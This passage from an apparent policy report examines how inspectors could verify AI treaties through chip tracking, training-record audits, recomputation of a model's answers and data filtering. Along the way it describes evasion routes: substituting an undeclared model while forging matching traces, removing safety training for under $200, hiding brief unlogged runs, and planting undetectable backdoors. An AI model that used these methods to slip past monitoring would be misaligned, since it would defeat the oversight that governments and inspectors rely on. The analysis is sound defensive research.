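These results also assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips are unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. They cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

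Baker and colleagues therefore rely partly on people. Their scheme has six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology and could begin at short notice. Large AI projects have involved many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could assign a small, closely watched team to a secret project, and would need fewer people as AI systems took over more of the work.

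### Costs and building times

In 2023 Baker roughly compared the cost of inspecting AI chips with the cost of IAEA inspections. He noted that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year and that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres. That would be enough inspections to visit each of 1,000 sites almost three times a year.

He then estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If a violation takes M chips out of a total of N, the number they must examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one is about

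2.3 × N/M.

Baker assumed that a violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. He also assumed a total of 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, which gave between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations a year. For comparison, he estimated that the IAEA was checking about 165,000 seals and other items a year. Epoch AI later counted 20.2 million chips, for which the same formula gives only about 465 to 4,650 examinations a year.

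Baker's third measure was lost production. He estimated that IAEA inspections reduce production at nuclear plants by an amount equal to about 0.002 per cent of world output, and that the reduction from chip inspections would be at most 0.006 per cent, even if AI chips produced everything in the economy.

These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They cover only the inspections, not the development and manufacture of secure chips. They also depend heavily on M. If a violation required only 1,000 chips rather than 10,000, inspectors would have to examine ten times as many. And the formula assumes that inspectors can recognise a tampered chip.

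Later work suggests that hardware would cost more than inspectors. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Adding separate devices to existing chips should be cheaper, but the most precise version might need one device per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack of servers would be enough if governments accepted larger errors.

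| Scheme | Main assumptions | Main cost | Time to build | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments badly want an agreement, but a cheat may spend billions to get round it | Giving inspectors and cameras access to data centres | Under a year for a registry, two to three for location checks with FlexHEGs | Telling what known chips are doing when the owner disguises it |
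| Baker and colleagues | A violation needs thousands of chips for several months | Replacing insecure chips or adding millions of devices | Short for whistleblower schemes and interviews, unknown for technical checks that still need research | Security features inside the chips |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Only specialised AI chips matter, and owners move them all to monitored sites | Monitoring, which costs more as smaller sites become dangerous | Tracking of new chips is possible now, but other parts are unfinished | Finding hidden sites |

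The three schemes have different weak points partly because they allow different fallbacks. Koopmanschap and Barten are not very worried about declared chips because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power to the whole site. That would certainly stop a violation, but few owners would agree to it. Their analysis leaves out commercial and sovereignty objections, which could prevent an agreement before the technical limits matter.

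Baker and colleagues rely more on redundancy. If each of their six layers had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88 per cent. Real failures would not be fully independent, because the same government may control the building, the staff and the chips.

### The owner holds the hardware

IAEA inspectors bring many of their own instruments to a nuclear plant, but with attestation the main instrument is inside a chip that belongs to the state under inspection. The state's engineers can keep a chip in a laboratory for months, practise tampering with as many copies as they like and control the chip's surroundings.

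Physical attacks on attestation have succeeded. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after making the chip, so one such flaw could undermine millions of chips already in use.

Some proposed remedies change how chips are designed and made. Baker and colleagues recommend putting the security functions in a small, separate part of the chip, publishing its design and paying outside experts to attack it. Inspectors could then scan finished chips to check that they match the published design. Manufacturers have reason to resist because better security can slow a chip or delay its release.

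Other remedies apply after the chips are installed. If the chips are in cases that reveal tampering and inspectors open a random sample, an owner who has managed to attack a chip in a laboratory must still alter a large number of working chips without leaving a trace on any that inspectors later pick. Cameras and employees who might report the tampering make this harder. Inspectors could also rely less on the owner's chips by using taps, power sensors and trusted clusters, built with parts from suppliers they trust. These devices need protection too, but they can be simple, and their designers don't have to sacrifice security for speed.

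The owner fears instead that the check could be used against them. A dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025 showed how easily this fear arises. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. That May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to include a way of verifying their location. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, as well as claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

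Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and argued a few days later that a built-in off-switch would help hackers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and China also had a commercial motive, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But the general worry was reasonable, because a foreign government can use location checks to find a chip and can turn it off if it controls the chip's licence.

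Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reassure owners. All parties would use the same simple devices, with published designs that they might develop together. Owners could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and keep them disconnected from the internet. For licensing, a shutdown could require approval from several parties, so that no single government could order one. Published designs also help anyone trying to cheat, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some checks secret. This secrecy would bring back part of the suspicion that publication was meant to remove.

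### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Neither of the two main political commitments of autumn 2026 provides for checks on chips or data centres. On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements.

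Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team that tests those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The third layer is a form of verification, because someone outside the company checks whether its safeguards work. But the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or prescribe a method of testing. It is also an arrangement between the American president and American companies, so it gives China no way to check anything.

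The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in the same month. They agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to government statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The two sides were due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

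Before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, set out four aims for the talks: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these requires either side to declare its data centres or let anyone inspect them. The alerts also depend on each government choosing to report its own accidents.

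After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so no text defines what counts as involvement or how to check it.

Baker argues that a limited system can still lead to a stronger one. The IAEA, for example, at first inspected only research reactors and later extended its inspections to all of a state's nuclear facilities. The White House accord could also lead to a stronger system if its auditors gained experience that governments later used. For now, the companies have promised to meet regularly to work out common standards.

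## Checking that a running AI model is the declared one

Inspectors face a new problem when a data centre's owner promises to run only named models, because a model is a file with no serial number. The owner can replace it without changing the building, the chips or the cables.

Most methods for identifying a running model were developed for commercial settings. Many companies serve models that others developed, and they can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper one. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a customer who pays for a model with 70 billion weights cannot tell from the answers alone whether a model with 7 billion produced them.

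An inspector who finds a mismatch still has to find the cause, because honest mistakes can look much like cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests of companies serving the Kimi K2 model, some of which scored only 61 to 72 per cent similarity to a reference version in how the model used tools. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and caused the company's model to put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

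### What a developer could declare

Governments have no standard form for declaring a model. The table sketches one, and its last column is written for inspectors from a rival state that must not get a copy of the model.

| Entry | What the developer would state | Can a rival check it without a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The number and size of the network's layers, and how they connect | Yes in principle, with a cryptographic proof or on a computer that both sides guard |
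| Training data and code | A hash of every file | Only by rerunning parts of the training on a guarded computer |
| Training record | The order of the data, the settings and regular saved copies of the weights | In the same way, though existing methods hand the files to the inspectors |
| Weights | A hash of the exact file in use | Yes, if the inspectors can connect the hash to the running model |
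| Intended objective | A description of what the model should do and refuse to do | No, although inspectors can test how the model behaves |
| Permitted tools | The programs and online services that the model may use | Partly, from network records and by replaying tasks |
| Later updates | A new hash and a reason for each change | Yes for announced updates, while an unannounced one should cause mismatches in later checks |

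The entry for tools matters because a model that can run programs or send messages can do more than one would expect from its weights alone. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that developers commit in advance to how closely a replay of a task will match the original. In its tests, models that wrote code repeated their work exactly. Prose varied so much that the test could require only 10 per cent of the characters to match. But outputs from different providers matched by 11.4 per cent on average, so a substitute model could pass the test for prose.

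### Committing to exact weights

A hash can seal a model's weights, as it seals the drone records in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. SHA-256, a standard hashing method, reduces a file of any size to a 32-byte code, which the developer can give to inspectors without revealing the weights. The developer cannot later pass off other weights as the declared ones, because nobody knows how to find a second file with the same code.

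Even a tiny change to a model produces an unrelated hash, so comparing hashes does not show how similar two models are. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. This changes the file and therefore its hash, so developers would have to declare every version they use.

A hash identifies only a file. A developer could commit to one model's hash, keep that model on a disk and serve another to users. Inspectors therefore need evidence that connects the declared file to its training and to the answers users receive.

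### Spot-checking the training

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and Yaghini (2021) proposed a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. Training involves many small random choices, so the intermediate weights contain information that only the real trainer should have. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and a verifier can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next. Jia and Yaghini argued that forging such a record would take at least as much work as real training.

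Other researchers later found ways to forge the records. The method also assumed that a forger would want to spend less than the real trainer had. That is a reasonable assumption about a thief, but not about a state that wants to hide a forbidden training run.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) adapted the idea to rules on large training runs. Inspectors would have logged snapshots of the weights from a data centre, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained each one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then worked out how to test such a record:

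1. The developer hashes every item of training data and combines the hashes into a single number. That number determines the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves a checkpoint after each segment.
3. Inspectors receive the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. They run cheap tests on every segment, looking for odd jumps in the weights and for signs that the model did not learn from the declared data.
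5. They retrain suspicious segments, and a few random ones, and compare the results with the developer's checkpoints.

The first step makes it hard to invent a false history, because changing one item of data changes the order of all the others. In the last step, the retrained weights never match exactly, so inspectors measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

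error = |R − W| / ½(|R − V| + |W − V|).

V is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the developer's checkpoint at the end, and R is the result of retraining. The bars denote the distance between two sets of weights. Inspectors accept the segment if the error is no larger than ordinary differences between computers would cause.

A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and the tests that need little compute check for this effect. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data supposedly used just before it was saved, the developer probably skipped that data or made up the checkpoint.

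Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in 18 segments. They also checked published records for models with up to a billion weights. Testing 1 per cent of the data in each segment exposed several kinds of forgery, including a record that joined two separate training runs. The testing took 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training.

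That figure does not include retraining. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added data to one segment of the training run, either 50 per cent more of the same kind or 5 per cent of a different kind. The 1 per cent sample missed the addition, since inspectors cannot test for data they do not know about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed that the record was false. Without that clue, inspectors who retrained three of the 18 segments at random would have had only a one-in-six chance of finding the altered one, and would have needed a sixth of the computation used for the whole training run.

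A modest amount of extra data in a few segments could still go undetected, as could small changes that plant a hidden behaviour. The experiments also used small models, whereas a model with 100 billion weights is about 800 times the size of GPT-2.

The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the developer cannot hash data that the model has yet to produce. This gap has become more important since 2023. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a partial solution, used when training a model this way on computers belonging to many different people. The organisers did not trust those computers, so they checked that each batch of attempts came from the right model, rewarding valid batches and penalising invalid ones. These checks show which model produced the new training data, but not that the developer then trained on it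 as declared.

Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some proof of training. Choi and colleagues' proof-of-training method would be hard to use between rivals as it stands, because it gives inspectors the developer's data, code and weights. They suggest running it on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and releasing only hashes. The inspectors would also need hardware that can reproduce parts of the original training run, which may be expensive.

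### Recomputing the answers

Checking answers takes much less computing than checking training, so inspectors could do it routinely. A basic version would work like this:

1. The developer logs every request and answer, with the settings used, and gives the inspectors a hash of the log.
2. The inspectors pick entries at random.
3. The developer loads the weights into a trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the declared hash.
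4. The cluster runs the chosen requests and answers through the model and checks whether the model would have produced those answers.

The last step takes less time than generating the answers. A model has to write one token at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, but it can check all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a speed advantage of three to five times, and *INTELLECT-2* reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation.

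The same model can give different answers to the same request. Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets a total of 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

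The order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling together. The differences are tiny, but sometimes two candidates for the next token are almost tied, and rounding determines which one the model picks. That choice may change the rest of the answer. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model with 235 billion weights answered the same request 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

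Inspectors who demanded identical answers would therefore accuse honest developers. If they accept small differences, a cheat can try to hide within them.

### Allowing for rounding

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the calculations inside the model instead of the words it writes. As the model writes, the developer records the 128 largest values in its last internal layer every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. Each record takes up 258 bytes. Inspectors then recompute the values and count how many of the 128 differ clearly in size.

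The tests covered four models with between 8 and 70 billion weights. When the same model ran on different chips or with different software, at most 28 of the 128 values differed. At least 67 differed when the developer had secretly altered the model's instructions, and at least 125 when another model had produced the answer. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differing values and had no false alarms or missed changes.

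These were fairly easy cases, and TOPLOC's designers acknowledge that slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that TOPLOC detected 82.59 per cent of attacks in its comparison, while the rival method detected 96.02 per cent. A developer of a competing method has some reason to pick tests that favour it, but the result suggests that TOPLOC's perfect score depended on the kinds of cheating its designers tried.

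TOPLOC also has a more basic weakness. A developer could have another model write an answer, then run the declared model once over the finished text and record the values from that run. The record would match perfectly. A government could use this method to run a forbidden model and generate the evidence with the declared one.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking how the developer's software chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds some random noise and picks the highest total. A computer generates that noise from a starting number called a seed, so inspectors who know the seed can reproduce it. For each token in the log, they calculate

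gap = highest total − total for the logged token.

Suppose the inspectors get a total of 7.31 for "river" and 7.30 for "stream", and the log contains "stream". The gap is only 0.01, so rounding could easily explain why the log has "stream" instead of "river". If the log instead contains a word with a total of 4, the gap is 3.31, and the declared model probably did not produce that word.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and about a million tokens for each of nine set-ups. When the developer was honest, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a cheaper-to-run copy with weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The method costs the developer nothing extra to run.

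Its weak results came from the 30-billion-weight model, when the inspectors had to allow for several types of chip. The wider tolerance this required hid the two smallest changes, one of them a slight increase in randomness. When the inspectors used the same chips and software as the developer, they caught both within a few thousand tokens.

### Reproducing the rounding exactly

Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that inspectors need not tolerate any rounding differences, because these are almost never random. Two chips of the same type gave bit-for-bit identical results when they ran the same software on the same work. The exception was software that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive, which affected only some models with heavily rounded weights.

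The developer would have to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights in use;
- how the chips divide the work;
- the software versions;
- the number of requests processed together at each step.

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is a single number per step. Inspectors could then reproduce the answers on identical chips or imitate the chips in software. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia chip on ordinary processors. In one test on a model with 4 billion weights, it predicted about 71 million intermediate values without error.

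If this works at scale, rounding helps the inspectors, because slipping extra requests in alongside the declared ones often changes the order of the additions and leaves a trace in the results. An exact match also leaves a developer less room to encode secret messages by choosing between nearly tied words. But some newer software, including DeepSeek's for its V4 model, gives the same results however many requests the chips handle together, which makes recomputation easier but removes the trace of extra requests.

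Cankaya's work covers only Nvidia chips and finished models. Training uses more operations whose order varies unpredictably, although developers can often choose predictable versions of them.

### Hiding the weights during a check

All these recomputation methods need the weights, which the trusted cluster protects with guards and locked rooms. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The developer commits to the weights with a hash, runs the model and computes a proof that those weights produced the answer from the request. Inspectors check the proof against the hash, the request and the answer without seeing the weights.

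These proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues report that the zkLLM system takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each step of a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prepare and 18 days to prove. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* estimates that such proofs add 1,000 to 10,000 times the computation needed to run the model.

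*NanoZK* (2026) divides the proof by layer, so inspectors could save time by checking only some layers. It describes an attack in which a developer who knows which layers the inspectors will check tampers with the others. So the inspectors would have to choose the layers unpredictably, after the developer has committed to the calculation.

A protected processor is much faster. It runs only code that both sides have approved, and it hides the weights from the inspectors and the test questions from the developer. Scher and Thiergart suggest using one to confirm that the model a government tests is also the model it deploys, by checking that the code and weights are the same both times. Like attestation, this works only if the chip can resist attacks by the state that owns it.

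Other methods do not need the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the pattern of its one-token answers to chosen questions, using at most a few hundred tokens per check. Inspectors first have to record this pattern from a copy they trust, such as the original developer's service. For a rival state's secret model, no such copy exists unless both sides set one up together. A developer who recognises the test questions could also send them to the declared model and everything else to another model.

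| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Result | Extra cost to the developer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues) | 70 billion weights | No errors | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Another model may have written the answer |
| *TensorCommitments* | 13 billion in the comparison with TOPLOC | 96 per cent of attacks detected | About a tenth of a second after each answer | Does not prove the whole calculation correct |
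| DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | 30 billion | Detected weights rounded to four bits within 300 tokens | None | Small changes can escape when chips differ |
| Exact recomputation (Cankaya) | 4 billion for the software imitation | No differences | One extra number per step | Nvidia chips and finished models only |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | All attacks detected | About 30 minutes per token | Far too slow for routine use |

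Several of these designs rely on the cheat wanting to save money. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces*, for example, the developer commits to a summary of the model's internal activity before learning what the inspectors will check. This adds an overhead of at most 2.1 per cent. A developer who secretly served a different model would have to run the declared one as well to produce a genuine summary. That removes the savings from using a cheaper model, but a government with a military reason to cheat might be willing to pay for both.

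*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys a wider range of checks and finds a similar mismatch. The checks that work today are of limited use for treaties, and most of those best suited to treaties need more research or are still speculative.

### How many answers to check

Inspectors do not have to recompute everything. Suppose 1 per cent of the answers in a log come from an undeclared model, and recomputing any of them would expose the mismatch. If the inspectors pick 300 answers at random, the chance that they find at least one is

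1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

As with the drone records, the number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the log. Cankaya calculates that if violations are rarer and only 0.1 per cent of entries are false, 3,200 samples give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Imitating the chips for that many samples every day would take about 30 server processors, assuming typical answer lengths and a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token.

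The calculation assumes a perfect test and a complete log. If the test recognises a false answer with probability s, and a share q of the false answers appears in the log, the chance of finding at least one falls to about

1 − (1 − 0.01qs)³⁰⁰.

| Share of false answers in the log | Test recognises all of them | Test recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 78% |
| Half | 78% | 53% |
| One in ten | 26% | 14% |
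| None | 0% | 0% |

Inspectors can compensate for a weak test by taking more samples. If the test recognises half of the false answers, about 600 samples bring the chance of detecting at least one back to 95 per cent. More samples would not help if the developer left every false answer out of the log.

False alarms make cheating harder to detect. If the test catches every false answer but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones, an honest developer would set off about three alarms in 300 samples, and the cheat about six. To keep the risk of wrongly accusing an honest developer to about 3 per cent, the inspectors would have to require at least seven alarms before making an accusation, which would reduce their chance of catching the cheat from 95 to about 39 per cent. They could do better by taking more samples or by rechecking flagged answers with a more precise method, such as exact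 recomputation, which an honest answer should never fail.

Detecting activity missing from the log depends mostly on other checks. Network taps could reveal answers that left the building without being logged, and compute accounting could reveal that the chips did more work than the log records. Scher and Thiergart regard the need to know about every running copy of a model as a major difficulty. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. This would help with the declared model, but an undeclared one could run elsewhere.

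### What a perfect match proves

If the log is complete, the hash matches, and all 300 answers come out the same to the last bit, the inspectors have good evidence that the declared weights produced nearly all the answers. If the training record is also sound, they have some evidence of how the developer made those weights.

Inspectors who have confirmed that the running model is the declared one do not yet know whether it pursues its declared objective. Baker and colleagues have inspectors first verify that a model and its outputs came about as the developer claimed, and then, as a separate task, verify that the model has the properties the rules require. The second task requires testing how the model behaves, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage. Even a secure test of the right model may therefore not establish whether it has the required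 properties.

Inspectors can follow a pipe at a reprocessing plant to see where it leads, but they can't read a model's weights this way. If a developer declares that a model will refuse to help with cyberattacks, no particular group of numbers in the file contains that rule, so inspectors have nothing to compare with the declaration. A model trained to break the rule in some rare situation would also have its own hash and training record, and its answers would match just as well when inspectors recomputed them.

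## How easily changed software weakens the comparison

Checking a declared design is most useful when the object stays roughly as inspectors found it. The shielded pipes at Rokkasho should stay in place for decades, and even a converted B-52H remains conventional until technicians refit its parts. A model's weights are a file, which the owner can alter, replace or copy without changing anything an inspector could see. This difference weakens the comparison with bombers and nuclear plants in five ways, and each has a partial answer.

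### Undoing a restriction for less than $200

Developers usually restrict a model by training it, late in the process, to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can weaken that restriction by fine-tuning the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed it from Llama 2-Chat, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. The Air Force estimated that restoring a B-52H would cost about $150,000. It would have to spend that again on each additional bomber, whereas the altered model can be copied for almost nothing.

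The restriction is easy to remove because the underlying ability is still there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around what a model can already do. Similarly, the technicians who converted the B-52H capped much of the wiring instead of removing it.

An owner can also weaken the restriction by accident when fine-tuning the model on harmless data. An inspector who found an unrestricted model would therefore have trouble telling a violation from a careless update.

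A developer can make reversal harder by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, using biology topics that stand in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The stricter version of their automated filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models from scratch on the rest.

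They tested the models with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on the removed topics and about as well on everything else. These models also resisted training on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

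This large improvement in training steps adds little to the cost of reversing the filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversal would take about 10 chip-hours and cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. They assume that 10,000 training steps restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting a run of that length, so a full reversal may cost more.

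Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own test on models that learn patterns in proteins. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data that left out proteins from viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 for the largest model.

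Larger models did take much more computing to recover. One with 3 billion weights needed between 32 and 83 times as much as one with 150 million. If the same trend continued up to 100 billion weights, recovery would cost roughly $3,000 to $14,000. Nobody has tested this, and language models may behave differently, but even the higher figure is less than a tenth of the cost of restoring a B-52H.

More precise filters may help. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These comparisons measure how little the models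 learned, not how hard it would be to teach them later. When the researchers did try to teach them medicine, the token-filtered models were about ten times more resistant than a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to erase after training.

The missing data is like the parts that technicians took out of the B-52H, because the owner cannot easily restore the ability without it. The low cost estimates assume that the owner already has the data. This is reasonable for viral proteins, since most of the data is public. If only a few laboratories held the data, obtaining it could take much longer than the fine-tuning, and someone might notice the attempt. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models themselves.

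Inspectors could also check that a developer had used a filter by running the same filter over the declared training data in a trusted cluster. O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 H100s to filter their training data. But the check would cover the model only as it was at the end of training, so inspectors would not learn whether someone had fine-tuned it since.

### A change that lasts an hour

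An eight-chip server could do ten chip-hours of fine-tuning in about an hour and a quarter, if the work divided evenly. The owner could then use the altered model briefly and reload the declared one before inspectors arrived.

Occasional inspections would cope poorly with this, as the formula used earlier for visits to Fordow shows. If inspectors make 12 random visits a year, the chance that one of them falls within a particular hour is about 0.14 per cent. With 182 visits, close to the rate the IAEA promised at Fordow, it is about 2 per cent. A 90 per cent chance would take about 20,000 visits a year, or one every 26 minutes. Inspectors at an enrichment plant may also find particles months after a change, whereas a deleted file may leave no comparable trace.

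The obvious remedy is to monitor the data centre continuously, so that detection no longer depends on when inspectors visit.

A complete log of the model's answers would work well too. If traffic is steady, a model altered for one hour produces one in 720 of a 30-day month's answers during that hour. Inspectors who recheck about 2,200 random answers from the month would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from that hour. Cankaya's example of exact recomputation involved 3,200 answers a day, so the work is manageable.

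An owner who planned to cheat for an hour would probably leave that hour out of the log. It would be 0.14 per cent of the month's computing, far too little to detect if compute accounting has an error of 5 per cent. Network taps might record the unlogged answers as they left the building. But Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to get round both taps and built-in chip features until research advances substantially.

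Their scheme also deliberately leaves small users alone. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would provide about 2.9 million chip-hours, almost 300,000 times the ten chip-hours the fine-tuning would need. To catch every run that small, inspectors would have to watch almost everyone who owned a server with AI chips. Continuous monitoring is therefore much better suited to a rule about what a large data centre runs than to a ban on anyone altering a model.

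### Copies that leave nothing missing

Material accounting works because uranium cannot be in two places at once. If a state moves 10 kilograms to a hidden plant, the declared plant is 10 kilograms short. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from the declared site. Inspectors could match the hash there every day while the same weights ran somewhere else.

The file is also small enough to fit on a portable drive. The example model, with 100 billion weights, takes up 200 gigabytes. Sending it over the slow links described earlier would take almost two days, long enough for someone watching the traffic to notice. Searches at the door could find portable drives.

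Keeping the weights inside one closely watched data centre, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, is difficult because inspectors would have to guard them against the government under inspection, which owns the weights and controls the building, rather than against outsiders, as companies do. The government may also have made a copy before the inspectors arrived. If a developer has already published a model's weights, as many have, there is no practical way to recall the copies.

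But a copied file can't run without chips and electricity, which the owner can't copy. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Chip tracking limits large-scale use much more than small-scale use. The 200-gigabyte model would fit in the memory of three H100s, so a single eight-chip server drawing about 10 kilowatts could run it. Suppose, for illustration, that this server can answer 200 people at once. A secret team of 200 would need only one server, while a service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide.

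The protection weakens as developers learn to get the same results from smaller models. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the number of chips needed for some dangerous task halves every year. A task that needs 10,000 H100s today would need 1,000 in a little over three years and 100 in less than seven. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, the chips would then fit in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning, whereas today they would need a building with conspicuous cooling equipment.

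Baker wants any threshold in the rules to fall as the computing needed for dangerous work falls. This would keep the rules relevant, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart similarly think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a state could combine several sites of about 5,000 chips each for one large training run.

The best models should still need many chips for some time, so inspectors could concentrate on those models. But any particular model may not stay ahead for long. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that published models are only six to twelve months behind the ones that companies keep private. A treaty based on counting chips could therefore delay the spread of an ability, but would be less likely to prevent it.

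### No known equivalent of a bomb bay

An inspector can look for a bomb bay because aircraft designers put the equipment for dropping bombs in one place. Training does not arrange a model's abilities so neatly. Rathi and Radford prefer to filter the training data partly because, they say, models are not organised in a way that makes it easy to remove one ability afterwards.

Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, may eventually help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that safety fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Rathi and Radford used a tool from this field to separate a model's internal activity into recognisable features, then used those features to decide which tokens in the training data were medical.

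These results are useful but fall well short of what an inspector needs. A feature that becomes active when a model reads about medicine shows that the model recognises the subject, but not what it would do if someone asked for help, or that it has no other way to reach the same answer. To confirm that a model lacks an ability, an inspector would need to know every form the ability could take inside the model, and researchers have no general method for establishing that.

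There are also theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest developer who supplies a bank with a model for approving loans and wants to build in a backdoor. The backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the model's decision when an application contains a secret signal.

They proved that a developer can plant a backdoor in any model undetected, as long as the bank can only submit applications and see the decisions. The backdoor responds only to a valid digital signature, so nobody without the secret key can find a single application that the original and altered models would treat differently. Running more tests would not help unless the testers could break the signature scheme.

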